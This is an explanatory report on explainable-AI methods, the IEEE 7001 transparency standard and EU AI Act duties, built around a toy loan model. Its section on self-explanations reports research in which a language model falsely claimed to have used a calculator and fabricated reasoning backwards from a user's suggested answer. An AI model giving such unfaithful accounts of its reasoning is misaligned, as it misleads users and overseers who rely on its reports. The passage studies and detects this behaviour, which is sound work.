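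Their method, integrated gradients, avoids this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the input *x*:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *F* is the model, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations along the line are enough. As with SHAP, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

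The baseline is an input meant to represent the absence of any signal, such as a black image or, for text, a list of zeros. With a black baseline, the formula gives any black pixel in the photograph a score of exactly zero, because the pixel doesn't differ from the baseline, even if the model identifies a black cat by its colour.

Integrated gradients can't work from the loan table alone, since there is no path between "low" and "high". One way to add a path is to code low income and small loan as 0, high income and large loan as 1, and use the formula 1 − *i* − *l* + 2*il*, where *i* is income and *l* is the loan. The formula reproduces all four rows of the table. With the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) as the baseline, each feature again scores −0.25.

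Integrated gradients and Shapley values sometimes give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, where the baselines are both 0 and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, which limits the output. Shapley values split the credit equally, because raising either number alone from 0 leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

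Each method comes with a proof that it is the only one to satisfy certain requirements, so such proofs can't settle which to use. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and they supply four alternative sets of requirements under which the method is unique.

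### Anchors: a rule that settles the output

A list of scores doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. In a positive film review containing "not bad", LIME may give "not" a positive score, and a reader could wrongly expect the word to help in other reviews. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore replaces the scores with an if-then rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets, and any other input that meets them will almost always get the same output. In the paper's example, the model almost always labels a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad".

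Two numbers describe a rule *A*:

$$\mathrm{precision}(A)=P\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid A(z)=1\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{coverage}(A)=P\bigl(A(z)=1\bigr)$$

A rule's precision is the share of inputs meeting its conditions that get the same output as *x*, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet those conditions. The inputs *z* come from a distribution that the analyst chooses to serve as the neighbourhood. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues took rows from a validation dataset and fixed the features named in the rule. For text, they replaced the words not in the rule with similar words of the same part of speech.

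The basic search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything. At each step it adds the condition that gives the highest estimated precision, and it stops when precision exceeds a threshold (95% in the paper) with high statistical confidence. Among the rules that qualify, the best is the one with the widest coverage. Every estimate requires many runs of the model. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing and adapting rules from earlier searches.

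Anchors for a model trained on data from the lending website Lending Club were shorter than any the toy loan model allows. A credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For a borrower with a score between 649 and 699, the anchor for a good loan also required a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 50% | 100% |
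| Low income | 50% | 50% |
| Large loan | 50% | 50% |
| Low income and large loan | 100% | 25% |

Only the last rule passes the threshold, and it merely restates the application. But unlike the two equal Shapley values, it shows that neither feature was enough on its own. It gives no information about cases it doesn't cover, including what would happen if the applicant changed something.

### Counterfactual explanations: what would have to change

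In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose explanations for people who might want to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. For example, a lender could tell an applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Such a statement requires no knowledge of the model's internal logic, and the lender needn't reveal it.

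To find a counterfactual, the analyst keeps the model fixed and searches for a changed input *x′* that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

where *y′* is the desired output. The first term penalises inputs that miss the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the original. In practice, a program repeats the search with larger and larger values of *λ* until the output is close enough to *y′*. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by adding up the changes to all features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which are easier to understand.

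The choice of distance measure can determine whether a counterfactual gives sensible or absurd advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what would have to change for each prediction to equal the average. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, ordinary squared distance produced a counterfactual with a grade average of 5.3, above the usual maximum of 4. Adjusting the distance for each feature's spread gave a plausible grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

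Both versions also changed the student's race to white. Since the search makes only changes that help to reach the target, this is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to reach a different output.

The rejected loan applicant would have been approved if they had either asked for a small loan or had a high income. Each of these counterfactuals involves one change, so distance alone doesn't favour either. The loan size is more useful to report because the applicant can change it immediately. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals because the nearest one may involve something the person can't change.

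The counterfactual and the Shapley values explain the same refusal in different ways. The Shapley values of −0.25 divide the gap of 0.5 between this applicant's output and the average. They don't show that a smaller loan alone would raise the output by 1. An applicant who took both negative values as advice, and came back with a higher income and a smaller loan, would get another refusal. The counterfactual about the loan gives usable advice, but it doesn't show that income mattered just as much. It also holds only if everything else stays the same, including the model, which the bank may have replaced by the time the applicant returns.

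### Choosing a method for a question

Since the methods answer different questions, the choice between them should depend on what the applicant asks.

| The applicant's question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is my output lower than average? | SHAP or integrated gradients | Low income and large loan account for 0.25 each |
| Why was I not approved, when someone else with a low income was? | SHAP, with that person as the baseline | The size of the loan accounts for the whole difference |
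| Which of my details settled it? | Anchor | Low income and large loan together, but neither alone |
| What if I changed one detail a little? | LIME with a narrow neighbourhood | Moving away from either value raises the output |
| What if I asked for a small loan? | Running the model again | Approval |
| What would have to change? | Counterfactual explanation | Either the loan or the income, but not both |

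Anyone with access to the model can answer a specific "what if" question by running the model on the changed input, without an explanation method. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct queries because they proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing for questions of this kind. A counterfactual search is useful when the applicant has no particular change in mind. None of these answers replaces the full table, and Günther and colleagues prove that how much an answer reveals about other cases depends on how simple the model is.

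### Attribution graphs: tracing an output through a language model

Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, adapts LIME to language models by treating the words of the prompt as the features. The method alters the prompt, measures how far the model's range of likely answers shifts, and fits a weighted sum that gives each word a score. It needs no access to the model's weights, so it works on commercial models that customers can only query.

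Scores for input words don't show how a model gets from those words to its answer. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model may answer "Austin" by first identifying Texas, or it may have memorised a link between the two cities. The word "Dallas" would matter in both cases. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed attribution graphs to distinguish such cases (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal features that were active on one prompt, with arrows for their effects on each other and on the output.

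The method builds on sparse autoencoders but uses a related tool called a transcoder. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. It predicts that step's output from the input, using a small number of active internal features. This lets researchers trace how one feature affects another.

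Replacing the original steps with transcoders gives a more readable substitute for the model. The substitute is far from perfect. For an 18-layer test model, the best version chose the same next word as the original on only 50% of a set of test prompts. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms that make up the difference exactly. They also freeze attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, in the state it had on that prompt. With these adjustments, the input to each internal feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones. The arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

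$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *a* is how active *s* was on this prompt and *w* is the strength of the connection. There is no baseline input as in SHAP. The graph breaks down the activity on one prompt, and because of the frozen parts it may not hold for a different one.

A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes, including internal features, but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then label the remaining nodes and group related ones by hand. Because the graph describes the substitute model, they also test it on the original model by suppressing or activating internal features and watching the output.

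In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. For the Dallas prompt, the graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". It also had a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combined the two-step route with a shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it had used the intermediate step.

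Results this clear are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. One reason is that the graphs hold attention patterns fixed. When Haiku correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the letter came from the position of the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention.

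"Why not" questions are also difficult. Haiku has internal features that represent being unable to answer. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model didn't decline a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know what kept those features inactive, but a standard graph shows only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues address this by comparing a prompt that contains a famous name with one that contains an invented name, which serves much the same purpose as a baseline.

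The technique has spread beyond Anthropic. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library for models with downloadable weights. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling, which people had done slowly by hand.

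### Self-explanations: reasons in the model's own words

The simplest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. A self-explanation is text in which a model gives reasons for its own output. It may come after the answer, as a justification, or before it, as written reasoning (often called a chain of thought). A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece can depend on everything before it. A chain of thought can therefore influence the answer, while a justification written afterwards can't, though it may still correctly describe what influenced the answer.

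Lindsey and colleagues compared some self-explanations with attribution graphs. In one case, Haiku read a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. It then wrote that the symptoms pointed to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph showed that internal features for pre-eclampsia had contributed to the suggestion before the word appeared. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, so the stated reason matched the computation. In another case, the model recommended asking a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain, and justified this with a list of heart conditions. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had weighed those conditions against each other.

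Written reasoning can also be misleading. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku working it out. But when the problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. In a third version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. A reader would have seen an ordinary calculation leading to the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to match.

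*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives a procedure for this kind of comparison. It traces selected words of the written reasoning to build a small graph for each sentence. A mismatch is a reason for suspicion but not proof, because the graph only approximates the model.

A self-explanation can address any of the applicant's questions, including "why not" and "what would have to change", and needs no technical knowledge to read. But it is another output of the model, rather than the result of a calculation on the model like a Shapley value or a counterfactual, and it may be wrong in the same ways as the first output. Suppose the toy bank used a language model that followed the same lending rule, and it told the applicant, "Your income is too low for a loan this large." That would be true of this application, but it would also suggest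 that a higher income can only help. Under the bank's rule, a high income leads to refusal for anyone who wants a small loan. The applicant could discover this by submitting a second application, but not from the explanation alone.

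## IEEE 7001: levels of transparency for users, bystanders and experts

IEEE 7001 divides a system's stakeholders into five groups and gives each group its own scale, from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most that a system can achieve. Some levels require explanations computed from a model, but most require something else, such as a notice, a log or a record of how a company tested its product.

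### From an ethical principle to a published standard

In April 2016, the IEEE Standards Association started a worldwide programme on the ethical questions that autonomous and intelligent systems raise. As Winfield recounts in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, more than 1,000 volunteers worked on its main report, *Ethically Aligned Design*, and each committee also had to propose new standards. The first version came out in December 2016. Winfield's Robohub article *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), written within days, calls it a "Request for Input" and invites comments. Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, co-chaired the committee on general principles and later chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001.

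One of the general principles is that people should always be able to discover the basis of a system's decision. In a later edition of the report, IEEE recommends standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency" and suggests what these might contain. A care robot could have a "why-did-you-do-that button". Certifiers could see the algorithms and how the developers had verified them, and accident investigators could have a secure store of data like an aircraft's flight recorder. The standard includes all of these ideas.

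IEEE authorised the project in December 2016 as P7001, where the P marks a standard in development. Its standards board approved the final text on 8 December 2021, and IEEE published it as IEEE 7001-2021 on 4 March 2022. IEEE (2022) lists the standard as active and makes it available free of charge. IEEE retires standards that go ten years without revision, so this one is due for revision by about the end of 2031.

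Compliance is voluntary. Winfield expects pressure from licensing authorities, which can demand compliance for safety-critical systems, and from governments, which can make it a condition of procurement contracts. Companies might also comply to attract ethically aware customers.

The standard covers almost any system that can make decisions in response to input, regardless of how much human oversight it has. IEEE gives automated vehicles, care robots, medical diagnosis systems and chatbots as examples, and mentions a credit-scoring system that wrongly causes a loan rejection. The toy loan model is therefore within scope, and the training data of a real loan model would be too. The standard does not cover what one system discloses to another.

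### A definition centred on the recipient

In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) present the draft standard and the reasoning behind it. They cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73, but they consider the definitions in such guidelines vague. Since they doubt that any ethical value can have a universally accepted definition, they wrote a definition of transparency specifically for the standard.

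Under IEEE 7001, transparency means that a stakeholder receives information, either from the autonomous system itself or from the people who designed it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of detail that are meaningful to the stakeholder. Because the information may come from the designers, a manual or a record of development decisions can qualify, as can an output of the system.

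A draft from August 2021 changed the wording slightly, replacing "honest" with "truthful" and adding a sentence that warns against information that is technically true but framed in a misleading way. A bank that followed this wording could not tell an applicant refused by the toy model "Your income is too low for a loan this large", because that is true but misleading. Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) interviewed designers about this draft for *Mind The Gap*, and report that the published text has no significant changes that affect their study.

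The requirement of causal relevance excludes empty reasons like the one in the photocopier experiment, but it fits some of the levels only loosely. For example, a robot that announces it is a robot gives honest and useful information, but this explains little about why it took a particular action, such as turning left.

Explainability is defined more narrowly than transparency, as the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making processes. A plot of SHAP values that only an engineer can read may therefore contribute to transparency but not to explainability, although computer scientists would call it an explanation regardless of who was reading it. Winfield and colleagues chose the definition to stay close to the research literature while allowing for several audiences. They note that an explanation does not necessarily make a system's actions completely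 transparent.

### How the levels work

Two of the five groups, users and the general public (including bystanders), are non-experts. The three expert groups are safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Designers, manufacturers and operators apply the standard but are not among its beneficiaries. The standard therefore has no separate scale for developers who want to debug a model, although debugging is a common use of explanation methods. LIME, for example, exposed the flaw in the newsgroup dataset.

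Each level is a requirement, stated as a property of the system. An assessor decides, yes or no, whether the system demonstrably has that property. Winfield and colleagues settled on five levels as a compromise between making the scale fine and keeping its steps clearly different.

They also chose to push designers beyond current practice, rather than write levels on which most well-designed systems of the day would score highly. Level 1 generally covers what a good system already has or could easily add. Some higher levels depended on research still in progress in 2021, such as explanation methods for machine learning. In the August draft, though, they judged all the levels technically feasible, as quoted by Schor and colleagues.

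A yes-or-no test works best when the requirement is concrete, such as whether a robot has a data logger. "Accessible information" is harder to check, and a software engineer interviewed by Schor and colleagues complained about this. The engineer could not say whether a system met the requirement without knowing who the users were, what they needed to know, and whether they preferred to read or to watch a video. None of the user levels, as worded, includes a measure of whether users have understood anything, even though the definition requires information to be meaningful to them.

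For most groups the levels are cumulative, so a system that meets level 3 also meets levels 1 and 2. The user levels are an exception, because a designer may provide the interactive guide of level 2 instead of the manual of level 1, or provide both. An assessor can therefore report a single level for investigators but must list every level that a system meets for users.

### Users

Winfield and colleagues give a shortened version of the user levels for robots. The August draft uses more general wording and also fills in level 5.

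| Level | Robot version in the drafters' 2021 paper | August 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function, with a displayed or spoken answer | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's latest activity |
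| 4 | A "what would you do if ...?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation |
| 5 | Not defined | A running explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

Some of these differences arise only because the earlier table is an abridged version for robots, but level 5 is a real addition. The August wording of level 4 is less clear than the robot version, because "a given situation" could be one that has already happened. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, read level 4 as the ability to answer hypothetical questions, which matches the robot version.

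According to Winfield and colleagues, these levels are meant to give users well-founded confidence in a system. A person who lives with a care robot should be able to predict what it will do and should never be frightened by it. A "why" function lets them ask why the robot did something puzzling. A "what if" function lets them ask in advance what it would do if they fell or forgot to take their medicine, and gradually learn how it behaves.

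The examples in the standard's appendices show that not every system needs every level. For an AI that suggests medical diagnoses, the clinicians who use it should have levels 1 to 4. For a credit-scoring system, the standard recommends levels 1 to 3, because applicants deserve to understand their assessment and to seek redress if it is unfair or uses incorrect information. An applicant who was refused would probably also want level 4, to find out whether a smaller loan would be approved.

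Another example is a video website that stops some creators from earning money on potentially controversial videos. The recommendation here is also levels 1 to 3. Yet according to the description, creators need to be able to check beforehand whether the system is likely to flag something, which is a "what if" question and seems to belong to level 4.

### The public and bystanders

A bystander hasn't chosen to deal with the system and may not know that it exists. Level 1 for bystanders follows the proposed Turing Red Flag law, under which an autonomous system should be unlikely to be mistaken for anything else and should identify itself at the start of any interaction. The UK's *Principles of Robotics* already contained a similar idea, that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent".

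Further levels add warnings and information about the data that a system collects or records, because its sensors may capture bystanders. In the drafters' example of a hospital cleaning robot, level 2 involves visible cues that show where the sensors are and public information about what the robot stores and why.

Winfield and colleagues also want the public to understand the basics of these technologies, so that people can debate which ones are acceptable. They recommend public panels, documentaries and journalism without hype. A company can't supply all this for a single product, and the levels measure only what the system and its makers disclose.

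### The three expert groups

Safety certifiers need evidence that a system is fit for use. This includes evidence from verification, which checks whether the developers built the system correctly, and validation, which checks whether they built the right system for its purpose. At the lowest level, certifiers receive documents on both, including at least a technical specification. In the cleaning-robot example, descriptions of the system and its validation are at level 2, and a high-level simulation of the robot is at level 3. Higher levels may require the source code and everything needed to repeat the tests. For a system that learns, they may also require details of what is in the training data and where it came from. Certifiers should demand more evidence for more dangerous systems, so a car autopilot needs far more than a music recommender.

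Accident investigators arrive after the event and depend on what the system stored. As Winfield and colleagues summarise them for robots, their levels are:

| Level | Requirement for investigators |
|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | The same in a log that follows an open or industry standard, with high-level decisions added |
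| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools for displaying the log |

Level 4 transparency shows why something happened, whereas level 2 shows only what happened. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* illustrates this difference with driverless cars. Companies often voluntarily gave investigators data from simple event data recorders, but the data showed only what had gone wrong, not why.

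Winfield and colleagues expected level 2 to be technically easy, though few robots had such a log at the time. Level 3 was harder to meet because no recorder standard existed for robots in general, only for cars. *Crash Tracker*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that IEEE has since published a specification whose main requirement is a dedicated automated-driving recorder in vehicles that drive themselves, including those that may need a human to take over. Level 4 requires access to the inner workings of the control software, which a robot's ordinary programming interface doesn't usually provide.

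Lawyers and expert witnesses use the information given to the other groups, and especially need to be able to interpret an investigator's findings. The transparency levels for this group concern the company more than the machine. In the cleaning-robot example, level 1 is a certified quality management system, level 2 is an assessment of the product's ethical risks, and level 3 is a set of ethical governance procedures. Level 4 requires complete audit trails for all of these. A lawyer could use such records to show that a company knew of a risk, even if nobody could explain the decision that caused the harm.

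### Minimal compliance, assessment and specification

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A company could therefore comply by supplying a manual, even if it gave certifiers, investigators and lawyers nothing. Winfield and colleagues accept that this may be enough in some harmless uses, but they warn that the bare statement "system x is compliant with P7001" would be misleading. A proper statement gives the result for every group, because a high level for one implies nothing about the others.

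The procedure for an existing system is a System Transparency Assessment (STA). For each group, the assessor records which levels the system meets and the evidence for each. Suppose the toy bank prints its four rules in a leaflet for applicants and puts up a sign that software decides on loans. It has a specification and test reports, and it stores every application with the time and the output. It has no quality certificate and has never assessed the ethical risks. Its STA might look like this:

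| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 | Leaflet with the four rules |
| General public | 1 | Sign in the branch |
| Certifiers | 1 | Specification and test reports |
| Investigators | 2 | Time-stamped log of applications and outputs |
| Lawyers | 0 | None |

The investigators' row requires a somewhat generous reading, because the levels are cumulative and level 1 in the robot version is a recording of the surroundings, which a loan model doesn't have. The leaflet alone would have made the bank compliant, but the table is much more informative than the label "compliant" because it shows that applicants can't ask about their own case and that a lawyer would find no record of how the bank manages risk.

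Designers of a system that doesn't exist yet write a System Transparency Specification (STS), which sets the transparency levels the product must reach for each group and gives reasons for them. Winfield and colleagues recommend that designers also explain why they do not require higher levels. For example, a cleaning robot with few behaviours and no ability to learn does not need to log the reasons for its actions. The drafters want an ethical risk assessment to guide these choices, and expect designers to alternate between assessing risks and revising the specification. In general, the more harm a failure could do, the higher the levels should be.

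Neither procedure replaces a security review, and Winfield and colleagues want both to refer closely to existing security standards. In one of the draft's medical scenarios, a check confirms that the system encrypts patients' information and exposes it only to a defined list of providers. Transparency here means disclosing how the system protects the information, not the information itself.

### Which levels call for an explanation of the model

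Winikoff and colleagues apply the distinction between global and local methods to what users receive. The table extends it to the levels for all five groups.

| Group and level | What the person receives | Type of information |
|---|---|---|
| Users, 1 | General account of behaviour | Global explanation |
| Users, 2 | Interactive version | Global explanation, which the user builds up from single cases |
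| Users, 3 | Reason for the latest action | Local explanation |
| Users, 4 | Behaviour in a hypothetical case | Local explanation or direct query |
| Users, 5 | Adaptive running commentary | Repeated local explanations |
| Public, 1 and 2 | Identification, sensors, data use | Disclosure |
| Certifiers, 1 and 2 | Specification, test evidence | Process record |
| Certifiers, 3 | Simulation of the system | Global explanation |
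| Certifiers, higher levels | Source code, test materials, details of training data | Disclosure |
| Investigators, 1 to 3 | Recordings, inputs, decisions | Log |
| Investigators, 4 | Logged reasons | Local explanation, stored at the time |
| Investigators, 5 | Tools for displaying the log | Software for reading a log |
| Lawyers, 1 to 4 | Certificates, assessments, audit trails | Process record |

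The requirements to explain the model are mostly in the user levels. The levels for the public and for lawyers require no such explanations, so better XAI methods would not help a system reach them. A bank with the best available attribution software would still score 0 for the public if it had not put up the sign.

Even a global explanation for users need not be computed from the model. An engineer who designed a robot's behaviour can write the manual from the design documents. The designer of a system that learns from data has no such documents and has to find out how the model behaves. The global methods can help, but a leaflet based on the toy bank's flat partial dependence plots would mislead applicants.

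An interactive guide avoids that error by letting people try cases. Four attempts reveal the toy bank's whole rule. If a model had many features, users would see results only for the few combinations they thought to try.

The requirement for a "why" answer doesn't specify a method. For the refused application, the bank could report two Shapley values of −0.25, an anchor that names both features, or a counterfactual about a smaller loan. Each would provide a brief and immediate explanation, so each could pass the yes-or-no test for level 3, even though an applicant would learn different things from them.

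The order of levels 3 and 4 suits robots better than loan models. To answer "What would you do if I fell down?", a robot has to translate the question into a situation and work out a series of actions in it. A lender can answer the equivalent question by running the model again with a smaller loan, which is easier than producing a good explanation of the refusal. A lender might therefore reach level 4 before level 3, which the scale allows because its levels are not cumulative.

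No user level requires a counterfactual explanation. Winikoff and colleagues list this among the question types that the standard omits, along with "why not?" and questions that compare two outcomes, and they include these types in their own explainability scoresheet. The omission is odd in a standard that covers credit scoring, since without a counterfactual explanation an applicant who wants approval would have to guess at changes and test them one at a time.

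A more serious gap concerns the faithfulness of explanations. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models now answer "why" and "what if" questions fluently, and can adapt an answer to the person who asked. A robot with such a model could pass a check that these functions exist, even if some of its answers were as false as Haiku's statement that it had used a calculator. The standard's definition rules out false information, but Winikoff and colleagues point out that its medical example contains no question about where explanations come from or how anyone could know that they match the actual reasons. An assessor who applies the definition would have to test whether the explanations are true, as well as check that the system can produce them.

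The certifiers' simulation resembles a surrogate model because it stands in for the real system, but designers may build it from their knowledge of the system instead of fitting it to the outputs. As with a surrogate, a certifier has reason to check the simulation against the real system, especially in situations where an error would be dangerous.

Level 4 for investigators is easiest to meet when a robot follows explicit rules or plans, because the software can copy the relevant rule into the log. A neural network has no such rule to copy. A designer could log Shapley values with every decision, but their size would depend on the baseline. It may be better to keep the exact inputs and a copy of the model, so that an investigator can rerun the decision and choose an explanation method that suits the case. Level 2 already covers the inputs, but the drafters' summary doesn't list keeping the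 model as a requirement, and a company may have replaced it by the time an investigation begins.

### The drafters' own list of limits

Winfield and colleagues believe they were the first to try to write a standard on transparency. The field was so young that they found it hard to judge what they could reasonably require at the time, let alone over the life of the standard. They regarded deep neural networks, the hardest case, as a problem for explainability but not necessarily for transparency in general, since a company can still disclose its data, tests and logs.

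They also disagreed about how much interpretation to add. A raw log may mean little to its reader. An explanation generated by the system is easier to follow, but it may introduce errors or bias. A related question was whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand how it behaves as a whole, as is now the case for anyone who downloads the weights of Kimi K3.

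The drafters sometimes found it hard to foresee why a group would want transparency, and without a purpose they struggled to decide what to require or how to measure compliance. They were also unsure which medium was best. A diagram may be clearer than the written or spoken information that engineers tend to assume is needed, and in an emergency everyone nearby may need an alarm.

More transparency can also do harm. Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model. Transparency can also weaken security, because secrecy is often a first line of defence, and it can expose private information. For example, a child's robot toy that explained its behaviour might reveal something personal about the child. These conflicts are one reason the standard has no single recommended level and the drafters rely on a risk assessment for each system.

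The requirements were difficult to word because they had to be general enough for a chatbot and a vacuum cleaner, but precise enough for an assessor to answer yes or no on whether a system met them. The finished standard has two limitations. It doesn't tell designers how to build transparency into a system, and some of its higher levels called for techniques that were not ready for use. The drafters' examples are answering non-experts' "why" and "what if" questions, and thoroughly verifying systems that learn.

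They respond to the first limitation by saying that the standard gives people two clear procedures, one for assessing a system and one for specifying it. They respond to the second by saying that an assessment is especially valuable when it exposes gaps in the transparency of a machine-learning system. They want developers to be honest about how transparent a system is, even if every score is zero.

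The reply is convincing for gaps that the levels can detect, such as the missing audit trail at the toy bank. It is weaker when an explanation exists but is wrong or incomprehensible, because an assessor who checks only for its presence will record a pass. More specific standards could help by stating, for example, what a lender must include in a "why" answer. Winfield and colleagues hoped that committees would write such standards for fields like healthcare and autonomous vehicles, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, and saw them as one sign of IEEE 7001's success. IEEE lists no active projects for the group that wrote IEEE 7001.

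## Laws and other standards that set transparency by audience

IEEE 7001 is voluntary, but two European Union (EU) laws make some transparency compulsory. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets different duties towards different audiences, much as IEEE 7001 does. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about automated decisions that affect them. Standards bodies have also written voluntary documents on what to disclose and how to explain a model.

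### The AI Act, audience by audience

The AI Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is a deployer, and a bank that builds its own is both. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and law enforcement. They also include safety components of products, such as medical devices, that the EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate.

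| Audience | What they receive | Type of information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers of high-risk systems | Instructions for use (Article 13) | Mostly global, with help in interpreting single outputs | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| People who meet an AI system | Notice (Article 50) | Neither global nor local | 2 August 2026 |
| People affected by a decision | Explanation on request (Article 86) | Local | Unclear |
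| Authorities and certifying bodies | Technical documentation (Article 11) | Global, plus process records | Same dates as Article 13 |

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known circumstances that could lower that accuracy or put people at risk. Where appropriate, they must also report how well the system performs for particular groups. All of this information is global, though most of it comes from testing the system rather than analysing the model.

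Two items in Article 13 come closest to requiring local explanations, but they apply only "where applicable". The provider must describe any technical ability the system has to supply information that helps explain its output, and must give deployers what they need to interpret that output. A provider whose system has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe. But the general requirement that deployers can interpret outputs has no exception, so the provider would have to meet it in some other way. The instructions must also be "concise, complete, correct and clear", a test that the toy bank's misleading partial dependence plots would fail.

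Article 50 covers many systems that aren't high-risk, but the notices it requires don't explain how a system works. According to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026), providers must tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must add machine-readable marks to synthetic images, sound, video and text. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, some AI-generated text on matters of public interest, and the use of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features.

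The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 require a notice no later than the first interaction. For an exhibition room where cameras assign visitors to age groups, they suggest a visible notice at every entrance. This resembles the lowest levels for bystanders in IEEE 7001, but Article 50's duty is narrower. It doesn't require a sign for the friend who accompanies an applicant to the toy bank, because the friend doesn't interact with the model. According to Kowalski, the guidelines also exclude cases where a person passes on the AI's response, so a clerk could announce the refusal without mentioning the software. Article 26 would close this gap by requiring deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but the EU has postponed that duty.

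Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision can request an explanation if a deployer used the output of an Annex III system to make it, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer must explain the role the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken".

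The explanation is local, but it covers the deployer's decision, which may differ from the model's output. If a loan officer at the toy bank had overruled the model's approval, Shapley values for that approval would not explain the refusal. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 itself requires only that explanations be clear and meaningful.

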